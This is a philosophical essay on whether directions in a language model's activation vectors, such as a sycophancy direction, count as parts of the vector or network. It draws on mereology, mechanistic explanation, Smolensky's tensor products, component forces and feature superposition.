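Transitivity and supplementation are harder to apply to groups. If a goalkeeper is part of a team, transitivity makes her fingers part of the team too, and some philosophers conclude that membership isn't parthood. A parliamentary committee avoids this problem because it is a group of members rather than a member itself, and the members who don't sit on it can serve as the remainder that supplementation requires. But the British House of Commons sometimes considers a bill in a Committee of the whole House, on which every member sits. No members are left to serve as the remainder, so either this committee isn't a proper part of the House or supplementation doesn't hold for groups.

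Some philosophers reject supplementation for other reasons. Franz Brentano thought that Socrates was a proper part of sitting Socrates, although nothing has to be added to Socrates to get sitting Socrates. Most people will find it easier to give up Brentano's theory than supplementation. Transitivity and supplementation are useful mainly for ruling out candidates. The non-empty subsets of any set satisfy both, so satisfying them does not show that something is part of a machine.

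### Parts without a location

*Logical Parts* (Paul 2002) begins with the ordinary picture, in which a chair occupies a region of space and its proper parts are the smaller objects that occupy subregions. Atoms, pistons and whirlpools fit this picture. The redness of an evenly red ball does not, because it doesn't occupy any region of the ball that the roundness doesn't also occupy. A committee fits loosely, because its members are always somewhere, but it keeps its powers even when they are in different towns.

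The same requirement can apply to time, as with the first act of a play. Some philosophers think that people and chairs also have temporal parts, such as the part of a chair that exists only on Tuesday. This doctrine is controversial, but we don't need it to explain a whirlpool that lasts an afternoon, which is an ordinary spatial part that the river has only for that time.

In *Towards a Theory of Part*, Fine (2010) opposed restricting parts to material things. People say that words compose sentences and that movements compose a symphony, and they mean the symphony itself as well as its performances. Fine holds that there are many ways of composing a whole, each with its own notion of part. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kit Fine (1946—)*, one way is fusion, the simple summing that standard theories describe, and another is building a set from its members. A set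 can therefore have parts even if it has no location.

Something can help produce a thing without being part of it. David Lewis remarked that nobody's parents are parts of them, and that two numbers are not parts of their greatest common factor. Fine distinguishes literal from figurative talk by asking how far one can extend it. People say that a mother is "in" her child, but they can't go on to say that the child is built from the mother and father, or talk sensibly about replacing the mother in the child with something else. The slow movement of a symphony is literally a part by that standard, since a composer can build a symphony from movements and replace one with another.

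Paul makes the bolder claim that ordinary material objects are composed of their properties. On her view, a chair's redness and size are parts of it, just as its armrests are. She calls these properties logical parts. Koslicki also admits an unusual kind of part, an object's structure, but *Objects as Structured Wholes* (Koslicki 2008) uses a single parthood relation with fairly simple formal properties, whereas Fine has many such relations.

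Wallace (2021), in *The Polysemy of 'part'*, argues that people who make such proposals stretch the word "part" without noticing. Someone can run a race and run a business, but saying that she runs two things would be a bad joke. "Gin and the goalie are each parts of something" sounds similarly odd, though gin is part of a martini and the goalie is part of a team. Wallace concedes that people disagree about what sounds odd, and relies more on an argument about Paul's chair. Suppose the property of being cushion-shaped is a logical part of the cushion, and the cushion is a spatial part of the chair. If both are parts in the same sense, transitivity makes the property a part of the chair. Because it is a property, it must be a logical part, so the chair should be cushion-shaped, which it isn't. By the same reasoning, a white ball with one red panel would be red.

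Paul's answer is that transitivity holds within each kind of part and not across kinds. Wallace replies that if logical parts and spatial parts share no common notion of part, it is unclear why logical parts should be called parts. The argument depends on a premise that Paul never states, that an object has every property that is a logical part of it. Paul could drop this premise and say that the chair has only some of the properties among its parts. But she would then have to say which ones, and the obvious answer is the properties of the chair itself as opposed to those of its cushion. That answer brings back the distinction between having a property and having a part, which her theory removes.

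A blog reply, *L.A. Paul's logical parts*, raises a different problem. Many theorists hold that any collection of things composes something. If so, squareness and roundness compose something, which on Paul's theory would be both square and round. Paul can say that properties make up an object only when they are "together", but she treats togetherness as primitive, so her theory doesn't explain why squareness and roundness are never together.

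Hugh Mellor noticed that in a list of accepted examples, part and whole always belonged to the same kind. Propositions are parts of propositions, regions are parts of regions, and events are parts of events. The property of being red may well be part of the property of being red and round, but it doesn't follow that redness is part of a ball. In *When Are Objects Parts?*, van Inwagen (1987) went further and said that he could not conceive of anything that had both himself and a colour as parts.

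Fine's argument that not every part needs a location looks strong, since we can call the slow movement part of a symphony without first saying where it is. But his examples are mostly abstract wholes with abstract parts. Anyone who claims that a physical system has a part with no location should be able to say what operation builds the system from that part. Paul's is the only worked-out proposal here that would supply such an operation for properties.

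### Which division is right

A mug can be divided into a left half and a right half, or into a top half and a bottom half. In standard mereology, both divisions are equally legitimate. People who ask what the parts of a thing "really" are want a division that doesn't depend on how someone chooses to describe it. An engine has one, because its pistons, valves and spark plugs are already distinct before a mechanic lists them.

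Even so, the right division usually depends on what one wants to explain. Wilson and his co-author Carl Craver distinguish a complete inventory of a thing's material from a selective description of the parts that matter for some purpose. Any exhaustive list of parts will serve as an inventory, but an explanation can't use arbitrary parts. Explaining why a diamond is hard, for example, requires mentioning its atoms and bonds, and dividing it into a left half and a right half wouldn't help.

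A vague boundary is a much smaller problem than an arbitrary division. We can't say exactly where a whirlpool ends, but its location doesn't depend on how we choose to divide the water. Redness raises the more serious problem, because a scarlet ball is also red and coloured, and it is hard to see what would settle whether it has one colour part or three. The committee raises neither problem, because the parliament's rules determine which committees exist and who sits on them.

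A stricter version of this requirement is that one should be able to recover the parts uniquely from the whole. A chemist can do this with a molecule of methane, which always yields one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms. Addition doesn't allow this, since 7 could come from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2.

### Components of mechanisms

The standard account of mechanisms comes from a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver. According to Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a mechanism in this account consists of entities and activities. Entities are parts with properties such as location, structure and orientation. Activities are the things entities do that produce change, and they have a rate and a duration. An entity's function is the role it plays in the mechanism through its activities.

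On this account, location is one of the properties that define an entity, which is awkward for anything computational. Rabiza assumes that artificial neurons qualify as entities because they are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to hardware, but admits that the question deserves a longer discussion.

A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, and its working parts are the ones that contribute to that. A nerve cell's sodium channel has parts that swivel to open it, regions that let sodium through in preference to other ions, and sites where toxins bind. Wilson and Craver's explanation of how a channel opens includes only the swivelling parts and whatever they act on. The other regions are equally parts of the channel in the broad sense, but they aren't parts of the mechanism for opening it.

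Researchers often divide up a task before looking for the parts that perform it. For example, they might divide a parliament's work on a bill into debating, amending and voting. They then look for what performs each subtask, perhaps a committee for the amending and the full chamber for the voting. This second step is called localization. Researchers can sometimes inspect the component directly and sometimes have to infer it, but in both cases they are claiming that something in the system does the job.

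Two kinds of experiment can support the claim that a component is part of a system. In a bottom-up experiment, researchers change or remove the component and observe the effect on the whole system, while in a top-down experiment they change what the system is doing and observe the effect on the component. Both kinds support the claim that a piston is part of an engine, because jamming the piston stops the engine and opening the throttle makes the piston move faster.

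In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver also proposed ways to tell real components from convenient fictions. Roughly, a real component has a stable cluster of properties, several independent methods can detect it, and experimenters can use it to intervene on other things. It is also plausible given how the system normally works, and not just a product of strange laboratory conditions. Craver offers these considerations together as good reasons to believe a component is real, but they don't define what a component is.

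Intervention experiments alone cannot show that something is a part of a system. Repainting a red football green makes it harder to see on grass, and repainting it red reverses the effect. The experimenter can therefore control how visible the ball is by changing its color, but color is a property of the ball, not one of its parts. Craver's account of when a component is relevant to a mechanism requires the component to be a part of the system as well as to pass the experiments in both directions. The experiments show which parts matter, but they assume that the things being tested are parts.

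### Aggregates and organized systems

Parts determine a property of a whole most simply by adding up, as the masses of the grains do in a pile of sand. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, calls such properties aggregative, and in a 1997 paper he gave four conditions for them. The first, intersubstitution, is that the property stays the same when one rearranges the parts or exchanges them for similar ones. The second is that adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property. The third is that the property stays the same when one takes the whole apart and regroups the pieces. The fourth, linearity, is that no part increases or reduces what another contributes.

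The mass of a pile of sand meets all four conditions for being aggregative. The power output of an engine fails the intersubstitution condition, because the engine would produce no power if a piston and a spark plug were swapped. The distinction applies to properties, not to whole objects. The pile's mass is aggregative, but whether the same pile will slide depends on how the grains are stacked and press on one another.

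Truly aggregative properties are rare. The total current through a cell's sodium channels is close to the sum of the currents through each one, and neuroscientists often treat it as a sum. But Wilson and Craver point out that sodium entering the cell changes the cell's charge and the concentrations on either side of the membrane, and both affect the flow through every channel. The relationship is therefore not exactly linear, though the sum is still useful. They also mention the total excitation reaching a node in a connectionist network, a type of artificial neural network, as a property that is nearly aggregative.

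Wimsatt's regrouping condition implies that when many different divisions of a whole explain a property equally well, this is a sign that the property is aggregative. It isn't evidence that the whole lacks parts. Wilson and Craver note that half-grains would explain the mass of a pile of sand as well as whole grains do. Handfuls would too. The grains are still parts, with individuality and location, but dividing the sand into grains explains its mass no better than other divisions do. An engine's power, by contrast, depends on how its parts are organized, so cutting every piston in two would change the explanation of that power, even though the halves contain the same metal.

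### Gillett on the parts of wholes

Philosophers had complained that writers on mechanisms referred to parts without explaining what made them parts. Gillett responded in *The Parts of Science* (2013) with an account of constitution, the compositional notion he applies to individuals. On this account, a whole is a different kind of thing from its constituents. This fits a diamond or a nerve cell better than a pile of sand, which just has more of the mass that each grain has.

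According to Gillett, the constituents of a whole form a team, and many members of the team have spatio-temporal, powerful or productive relations to one another. Being next to something is a spatio-temporal relation. A chemical bond is a natural example of a powerful relation, since it affects what the bonded atoms can do. One protein pushing another is a productive relation. Gillett leaves open whether "many" should be "most" or "some".

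The word "or" appears to allow parts without a location. If powerful relations are enough to make something a member of the team, it might not matter where the member is. For instance, one parliamentary committee can refer a bill to another, and this relation depends on their authority, not on where they meet. But to accept parts without a location, Gillett would have to give up the requirement of spatial containment in his 2025 book.

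That requirement seems to come from his examples, and it doesn't follow from his 2007 definition of realization. Muscles, nerve cells and ion channels all have parts in definite places, so he had little reason to consider parts without a location. A defender of non-spatial parts could keep the definition and drop containment, but would then have to explain what else joins the team together.

### What dimensioned realization needs

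A part must be an individual, because the realizing properties must belong to something other than the whole. A candidate that is only a property of the whole belongs in a flat account, where the realizing properties belong to the whole itself.

The formal requirements are nearly as firm. Aizawa and Gillett, whom Endicott quotes, are among those who take realization to be transitive. If the properties of some proteins realize a property of a cell, and the properties of cells realize a property of a muscle, then the properties of the proteins also realize the muscle's property. The proteins therefore need to be parts of the muscle, which rules out any sense of "part" that breaks this chain, as "functional part" can. The definitions don't mention supplementation, but without it the bearer of the realizers might differ from the whole only in name. Brentano's theory counts Socrates and sitting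 Socrates as two bearers, but the difference between them seems unlikely to explain much.

Gillett's 2025 account requires parts to have a location, while Endicott's definition requires them to be proper parts but not to have a location. No one requires definiteness in its strongest form, a single division that is correct for all purposes. Endicott also requires the parts to explain the whole, which rules out divisions that explain nothing but allows several good divisions of the same thing.

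The mechanistic requirement has to be as broad as Endicott's, because a strict reading of Machamer, Darden and Craver would exclude even Gillett's diamond.

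## Whether the components of a vector are parts of it

Before asking whether a component of an activation vector is a part of the network, we can ask whether it is a part of the vector. The vector h = (2, 1), for example, equals (2, 0) + (0, 1), with one term for each coordinate. It also equals 2v + (0.8, −0.6), where v = (0.6, 0.8) stands for the sycophancy direction and 2v is the component of h along it. If every term in a sum that equals a vector is a part of that vector, then 2v is a part of h, but so are a great many other vectors.

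### How much of v is in (2, 1)

The remainder (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to v, but the terms of a sum don't have to be at right angles. Let e = (1, 0). Then

1.25v + 1.25e = (0.75, 1) + (1.25, 0) = (2, 1)

and h contains 1.25 of v instead of 2. The amount changes with the other vector in the sum:

| Other vector in the sum | Amount of v | Amount of the other vector |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | 2 | 1 |
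| (1, 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1) | 3.33 | −1.67 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | −1.43 | 3.57 |

In the last row, h contains a negative amount of v, even though it extends in v's direction. The dot product of h and v is 2 in every row because it depends only on h and v. So h and v alone determine how far h extends along v, but how much of h consists of v is indefinite until we specify which vectors make up the rest of h.

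Insisting on right angles, as the usual definition of a component does, causes trouble when two directions matter and are not at right angles to each other. Suppose e is the direction of a second trait. The dot product of h and e is also 2, so h has the component 2v along one direction and 2e along the other. These add up to (3.2, 1.6), which is more than h. The top two thirds and the bottom two thirds of a cake also add up to more than the cake, because they share the middle third. But no vector except zero lies along both v and e, so 2v and 2e share no piece that could account for the excess.

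Whether components meet the formal requirements depends on which terms of a sum we count as parts. The most generous rule counts k as a part of h whenever h equals k plus some vector. Since h = k + (h − k) for any k, this rule would make every vector a part of every other. For example, (100, −50) would be a part of (2, 1), with (−98, 51) left over, and (2, 1) would be a part of (100, −50). Two different vectors would then be parts of each other, which the formal requirements rule out. Supplementation would also fail, because it requires a remainder that doesn't overlap the part, and every vector would overlap every other.

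A stricter rule counts only components in the right-angled sense as parts, but parthood is then not transitive. The component of h along e is (2, 0), and the component of (2, 0) along v is 1.2v. The component of h along v is 2v, so 1.2v is a part of (2, 0) but not a part of h.

The formal principles do hold if we first choose a basis and count as parts only the vector's terms in that basis and sums of those terms. They hold for the same reason as for the non-empty subsets of a set. With the original axes, h has the proper parts (2, 0) and (0, 1), and with v and (−0.8, 0.6) as axes it has 2v and (0.8, −0.6). The vector's parts are therefore relative to a basis, and choosing the basis raises the problem of definiteness again. The original coordinates are weakly privileged in trained models, but that is no reason to choose a basis that includes v.

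To be an individual, 2v would also need causal powers of its own. A later layer takes dot products of h with rows of weights. For the row (1, 1), the dot product is 3, and we can attribute 2.8 of that to 2v and 0.2 to the remainder. But we can equally attribute 2 to (2, 0) and 1 to (0, 1), and the contributions from any other way of splitting h also add up to 3.

Normalization also makes a component's contribution depend on the rest of the vector. RMSNorm divides h by about 1.58, which leaves a reading of 1.26 along v. If we delete the remainder and keep only 2v, the divisor falls to 1.41 and the reading along v rises to 1.41. The component could still be a part, since what a piston does also depends on the rest of the engine. But this dependence raises the question of whether a term in a sum can cause anything, which philosophers of mind debated for years about an earlier generation of neural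 networks.

### Smolensky's tensor products

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple nodes that alter one another's activity. They observed that thoughts come in families. For example, anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. On the classical view, this is because thoughts are sentences in a "language of thought", and the two sentences contain the same words in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists can explain these families only with a network that also builds such sentences, and that such a network would merely implement the classical view.

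Vector addition alone can't represent who loves whom. If Jack is (1, 2) and Jill is (3, −1), their sum is (4, 1) whether Jack loves Jill or Jill loves Jack. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, traced this problem to networks that tie each concept to one fixed location. Such networks can combine concepts only as an unstructured sum, so "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" have the same representation.

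*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) avoids this problem by giving the roles vectors as well. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, lists every product of an entry of the first with an entry of the second. The tensor product of Jack's vector and the lover role's vector represents Jack as the lover, and the sum of such products represents a whole thought.

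For a small example, leave out the verb, and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the beloved role (1, −1). Then

Jack ⊗ lover = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Jill ⊗ beloved = (3, −3, −1, 1)

and the sum, (4, −2, 1, 3), represents Jack loving Jill. If they change places, the products are (3, 3, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 2, −2), and the sum is (4, 2, 1, −3). The same ingredients give two different vectors, as they should.

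The network can also recover the ingredients. It can find the lover in (4, −2, 1, 3) by taking the dot product of each half with the lover role. The halves (4, −2) and (1, 3) give 2 and 4. Dividing these by 2, the dot product of the role with itself, gives (1, 2), which is Jack. According to Smolensky, this recovery is completely accurate as long as the structure doesn't exceed the network's capacity. He also noted that every unit of the network can help represent every constituent. In the example, Jack and Jill both affect all four numbers.

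A network can even swap Jack and Jill without producing the vector for either of them. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation on honeybee navigation that reviews this debate, shows how a network of Smolensky's kind can do this with one matrix multiplication. In our example, the matrix only reverses the signs of the second and fourth numbers, which turns (4, −2, 1, 3) into (4, 2, 1, −3). The same matrix works for any two people. Yet we can't explain why reversing those two signs makes the beloved the lover without mentioning how the vector decomposes into people and roles.

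### Whether absent vectors can be causes

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, objected that Smolensky's constituents are not present in the network. To token a symbol is to produce an actual occurrence of it. For Fodor and McLaughlin, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if tokening the second always involves tokening the first. Nobody can token the sentence "Jack loves Jill", for example, without tokening the word "Jack". The terms of a tensor-product sum fail this condition. When the four units have the activity levels (4, −2, 1, 3), no units have the levels (1, 1, 2, 2), although that vector is one of the terms in the sum.

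Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that what doesn't occur can't have effects. If the constituents of a thought are to explain what the thinker does next, they must be able to act as causes, and Smolensky's can't. They were willing to grant that his vectors have constituents in an extended sense, but accused him of confusing a representation that has structure with one that represents structure. The phrase "a sentence of three words", for example, represents a structure that it doesn't have.

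Smolensky compared his sums to a musical chord. The sound waves of the notes merge into one complex wave, but a listener can still pick out the notes, so each seems to have its own effects. Tetzlaff rejects the comparison. He argues that waves that meet pass through each other unaffected, so the component waves of a chord are present with all their properties. But a tensor-product sum, he says, depends on mathematical relations among types of vector, whether or not the network ever contains instances of them. He also rejects a comparison with a chord recorded on a single magnetic track. The tape holds one pattern, from which suitable equipment can reconstruct each note. In his view, it doesn't also hold the patterns that separate recordings would have produced, so those patterns can't have effects.

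His contrast between waves and vectors may be too sharp. We can split the displacement of the air into waves in many ways, just as we can split a vector into components. The reason to count the notes as parts is that air at ordinary volumes carries each note as it would if the others were absent. The residual stream only partly meets that standard. It carries a sum forward unchanged between layers, but normalization makes the value a layer reads along v depend on the rest of the vector, as the change from 1.26 to 1.41 illustrates.

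Fodor held that a science is committed to whatever figures essentially in its explanations. Robert Matthews used this standard against him, arguing that Smolensky's explanations can't do without the constituents. Tetzlaff answers that the constituents figure in those explanations only as terms in a derivation. The reason for reversing two signs is algebraic and doesn't describe one event causing another.

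Tim van Gelder accepted in 1990 that the constituents are absent but denied that they had to be present. A method of combining symbols is concatenative if the symbols survive intact in the result, as words do in a sentence. Van Gelder argued that non-concatenative methods are just as legitimate if there are general and reliable processes for getting from the constituents to the compound and back. Tensor products meet this condition. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, conceded that such compounds have no symbols as parts, but compared them to abbreviations, which a system has to expand before it can reason with them in a general way. The sign reversal looks like a counterexample, since it is general and expands nothing. Chalmers also reported experiments in which structure-sensitive operations worked on distributed representations without expanding them first.

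Van Gelder still wanted the constituents to matter causally. He argued that a network's behaviour depends on its current vector's location in the space of possible vectors, and that this location depends on the vector's constituents. Tetzlaff replies that the constituents don't cause the vector to have that location, because the vector (4, −2, 1, 3) would lie in the same place if it had arisen by chance. He also cites experiments by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, who found that similarly structured expressions had similar locations in small networks, but that this pattern weakened as the number of units grew.

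According to Tetzlaff, some defenders of connectionism shifted to claiming that a vector's effects are caused by its having certain constituents, not by the constituents themselves. He rejects this too, but it is more promising than the others as an account of directions. Fodor and McLaughlin's argument counts against treating 2v as a thing that acts inside h. It has much less force against the claim that h acts as it does because it extends 2 units along v, since h does occur and does have that property. On this account, however, the component is a property of the vector and no longer a part with powers of its own.

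### What the wiring settles

Fodor and McLaughlin also complained that a vector doesn't decompose in only one way. Our vector (4, −2, 1, 3) shows the problem. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same four numbers equal

(4, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (−2, 3) ⊗ (0, 1)

and the lover is now (4, 1) and the beloved (−2, 3), who may be two other people or nobody at all.

Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replied that sentences have the same problem. Nothing in the string of letters prevents a system from dividing "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system gets the right words because its wiring makes it treat spaces as boundaries. Guarini argued that anyone who accepts this explanation should also accept that a tensor-product network gets the right people because its wiring multiplies and adds with particular role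 vectors.

Fodor and McLaughlin also worried about appeals to wiring because one can wire a network to do almost anything. Smolensky could build a network that can think that Jack loves Jill exactly when it can think that Jill loves Jack, but he could just as well build one in which the first ability comes with the ability to represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answered that this is true of connectionist networks in general but not of tensor-product networks, which must support the related thoughts to count as tensor-product networks at all.

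Guarini's reply refutes the charge that the decomposition is arbitrary, since two networks with different wiring would treat (4, −2, 1, 3) as different thoughts. But the decomposition then depends on the network that uses the vector, not on the vector itself. Guarini also didn't conclude that the terms are parts. He agreed with Fodor and McLaughlin that tokening the sum doesn't token its terms, except by accident, and he reserved the word "constituent" for the classical case. In his view, this difference keeps a tensor-product network from being a mere implementation of a classical one.

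The reply is harder to apply to a language model. Smolensky chose his role vectors and built the network around them, whereas nobody chose v before training. Kelkar and colleagues obtained the sycophancy direction by subtracting averages of activation vectors, and it need not match any row of weights. The rows can't serve as axes either, because a feed-forward layer typically reads from the stream with four times as many rows as the stream has coordinates, and the next layer has a different set. An appeal to wiring could still work for a particular direction if someone showed that later layers treat the component along it as a unit, but subtracting two averages doesn't show that.

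In *Language of Thought*, Aydede (1997) thought both sides had made too much of explicit tokening, the literal occurrence of simpler representations inside complex ones. He argued that a system has a language of thought if its complex representations are systematically built from simpler ones, their meaning depends on the simpler ones and how they combine, and its processes are sensitive to that structure. Whether the simpler representations are explicitly tokened is a question about implementation. So if Smolensky's networks meet these conditions, they have a new kind of language of thought and are not rivals to the hypothesis. Aydede left open whether any network does meet them without explicit tokening, because he thought neither side had shown whether this was possible.

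Aydede's position is attractive as an account of what a language of thought is, but it doesn't support the claim that components are parts. If a representation can have all the structure that explanation requires without containing its constituents, then finding structure in a vector is no evidence that the vector contains anything. The two sides of the original dispute never reached agreement. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. Fodor, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, and McLaughlin, in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, were still replying to Smolensky in 1997.

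### Component forces

Philosophers of physics have a similar argument about forces, which also add as vectors. Suppose two people pull a crate across ice, one east with a force of 2 newtons and the other north with a force of 1 newton. The resultant force is (2, 1). Two other people pulling with forces of (1.2, 1.6) and (0.8, −0.6) would give the crate the same acceleration. The argument is about whether the resultant has either pair of forces as parts.

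John Stuart Mill thought that when causes combine in this way, the full effect of each is present in the result. A crate that moves north-east has moved as far east as the first person alone would have moved it, and as far north as the second would have. Nancy Cartwright disagreed in the early 1980s. She held that the resultant is the only force that really acts on the crate, and that it is implausible to regard the component forces as literally parts of it. In her view, adding forces is a calculation physicists perform, not a process that occurs in nature.

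Jessica Wilson later reached a similar conclusion by a causal argument. If the resultant force is enough to produce the acceleration, and the component forces together are too, then the acceleration has two complete sets of causes. She thought the best way to avoid this was to deny that the component forces exist. The argument resembles Kim's worry about pain and brain states, and it applies to vectors too. If h determines what the next layer does, 2v and the remainder have nothing left to determine unless together they are h under another description.

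Olivier Massin has defended component forces. On his view, the resultant is what remains of the component forces after cancellation. If one team in a tug of war pulls left with a force of 5 and the other pulls right with a force of 3, the resultant of 2 to the left is the share of the first team's pull that the second doesn't counteract. The resultant isn't something extra, so there is no double causation. But this makes the resultant a portion of the pull to the left, whereas someone who thinks components are parts of a vector needs the resultant to contain both pulls.

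Defenders of component forces have an advantage over defenders of directions because they can point to the ropes. Each rope has a measurable tension, and these tensions make one decomposition of the resultant the right one. The nearest counterparts to ropes in a transformer are the outputs of its layers. Suppose one layer wrote (2, 0) and another wrote (0, 1). The first contributed 1.2 to the component along v and the second contributed 0.8, but neither wrote 2v. So even if component forces are parts of a resultant, and layer outputs are parts of an activation vector in the same way, that does not yet give us a reason to count 2v as a part of the activation vector.

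It is also doubtful that a vector's history gives it parts. Some connectionists proposed that constituents count as causes if they occurred in the network earlier and helped to produce the compound. Tetzlaff objects that a network would process the compound in the same way if it had arisen by chance, without its constituents ever occurring. Likewise, a later layer of a transformer receives only the running total, so it would respond to (2, 1) in the same way whether two layers or ten had written it.

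### Parts of a state and parts of a system

Even if there is a good sense in which 2v is a part of h, 2v needn't be a part of the network, because an activation vector is a state of the network. When a dancer stands with one arm raised, the arm is a part of her. The raising of the arm is part of her posture, but neither the raising nor the posture is a part of her.

Lormand gives the most explicit account of when one state is part of another. He holds that a language of thought must include complex symbols, which literally have other symbols as parts. When the symbols are states, each part must occupy a smaller region of space or time than the whole. One node's activity is part of the joint activity of two nodes, because it takes place only where that node is. But an object's being round isn't part of its being round and red, because both states are exactly where the object is.

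Lormand illustrates the second case with a drinks machine that Martin Davies described. The machine takes four kinds of token. A token's shape determines whether the customer gets coffee or tea, and its colour determines whether the drink contains milk. One mechanism responds to roundness and another to redness, so the two states have separate effects. Yet the round red token doesn't have a round piece and a red piece. Lormand therefore accepts that states can combine systematically, each with its own effect, without being parts of anything.

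By this test, a coordinate has a better claim to being a part than a direction does. If each coordinate of h belonged to its own node, the first node's having the value 2 would be a part of the joint state. That would not make the vector (2, 0) a part of h, because to token (2, 0) the second node would need the value 0, and it has the value 1. But h's extending 2 units along v depends on the values of both nodes, so this state is located wherever the whole state is. The same is true of its extending −1 along the axis at right angles to v. These two states coincide in space and time, like the roundness and redness of the token.

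Lormand considers a pair of nodes that he names Fred. If every state of Fred is located where Fred is, then the activities of his two nodes coincide, and neither is part of anything larger. Lormand rejects this because the nodes may be some distance apart, and light takes time to travel between them. Locating each node's activity at that node explains why one can't affect the other instantly. No similar argument separates the component along v from the rest, because v draws on both nodes, as does every other direction except the two axes.

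Lormand's notion of a part may be too narrow. The earlier remark that being red could be part of being red and round, although redness isn't part of a ball, suggests a looser one. Being at (2, 1) means extending 2 units along v and −1 along the axis at right angles to it. The first half of that description is part of the whole description in much the way that being red is part of being red and round. This seems a reasonable sense in which a component is part of a state, as long as we remember that other axes give other descriptions. But it doesn't follow that the component is part of the network, just as it doesn't follow that redness is part of the ball.

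If a direction is part of the state, and the state is part of the network, then by transitivity the direction is part of the network. Paul's theory that things are composed of their properties would make the state part of the network, since the state is one of the network's properties. But the theory would also make the network's other properties parts of it, including having 64 blocks and being slow on old hardware. A direction would then be part of the network only in a sense in which everything true of the network corresponds to a part of it.

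A more modest argument starts from Lormand's nodes. The activity of one node is part of the network's state, and the node itself is part of the network. We could adopt the general rule that a part of a state corresponds to a part of the system whenever it is the state of something smaller than the system. This rule is sensible and close to what Gillett and Endicott require of a realizer's bearer. But it excludes most directions, because a direction with non-zero entries in every coordinate does not belong to any smaller group of coordinates. If training produced a direction that used only a few coordinates, those coordinates would be the part under this rule, and extending along the direction would still be one of their properties.

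Perhaps the activation vector h is a short-lived part of the running machine. A whirlpool is an ordinary part of a river for an afternoon, and a stored vector occupies particular memory cells for a fraction of a second. This view is plausible, and it answers the worry that parts can't come and go with each prompt. But it supports counting h as a part much more than it supports counting 2v as one. On this view, h is a part of the machine because it occupies some of the machine's cells, and 2v occupies no cells that the remainder doesn't also occupy. To conclude that 2v is a part of the machine too, one has to argue that 2v is algebraically a part of h and that h is spatially a part of the machine. That argument mixes two kinds of part, as did the inference that Paul's chair is cushion-shaped.

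Finally, one could take the whole to be a run of the model instead of the model itself. A run is an event, and its stages are parts of it, as the first act is part of a play. The network's being in state h at layer 32 is such a stage, so any part of that state is arguably part of the run. Of the ways to connect components with a larger whole, this needs the fewest doubtful assumptions, but it concerns an event the network takes part in rather than the network. It may suit a particular episode of flattery, but a model can have a persona trait while nothing is running, so the trait belongs to the model.

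## Features in superposition and the test of distinctness

Nothing in a single activation vector favours a split that includes the sycophancy direction. If a model had a definite list of features, each with its own direction, the terms along those directions would be the natural pieces of the vector. Splitting the vector this way would be easy if all the directions were at right angles. But a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent far more features than that. Many researchers think models represent the extra features by using directions that are not all at right angles, which they call superposition.

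Superposition makes it hard to say whether two features are distinct. If they are, the network's state should determine how much of each is present, and either should be able to vary while the other stays the same. Spark plugs pass this test because a mechanic can find out how worn each one is and replace one without touching the others.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a stream with only two dimensions has to record whether a text is in French, whether it is about law, and whether it is rude. It could use three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

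a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair has a dot product of −1/2. The network records that a text is French by adding a to the stream, and a later layer detects this by taking the dot product with a. The other two features work the same way.

| Active features | Stored vector | Reading along a | Reading along b | Reading along c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
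| a | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interference is the effect of one feature on the reading of another. Since a + b = −c, a French legal text produces the negative of the vector that a rude text produces. A text with all three features produces the same vector as a text with none. If the features come in degrees, strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce the same vector as strengths of 3, 2 and 2, because adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the vector.

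This breaks several of the tests for parts. Suppose a text is French, legal and rude, and we count a, b and c as parts of the stored vector. That vector is (0, 0), so a whole with three parts is identical to a whole with none. Taking a away leaves b + c, which equals −a. Supplementation requires a remainder that doesn't overlap the part, but this remainder is only a with its direction reversed. Definiteness fails too, because many lists of strengths give the same vector. Counting only the terms in a chosen basis would restore the formal principles for a single vector, but a, b and c can't all be in the basis, because a basis of a plane has only two vectors. Dropping c would mean that the network had no record of rudeness.

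### Sparse activity and a nonlinear readout

Most features are absent from most texts, and the layers that read from the stream are not purely linear. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. When only a is active, ReLU turns the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5 into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values. When a and b are both active, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength.

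A better readout would recover the strengths exactly, as long as they are never negative and at least one of the three features is off. It subtracts the lowest reading from all three and multiplies the results by 2/3. For a and b together, the readings 0.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and then 1, 1 and 0. So if the features are sparse enough, the state determines how much of each is present. But the features then can't vary independently, since rudeness can't appear in a text that is already French and legal. No readout can remove this limit, because two numbers aren't enough to recover three amounts that vary independently.

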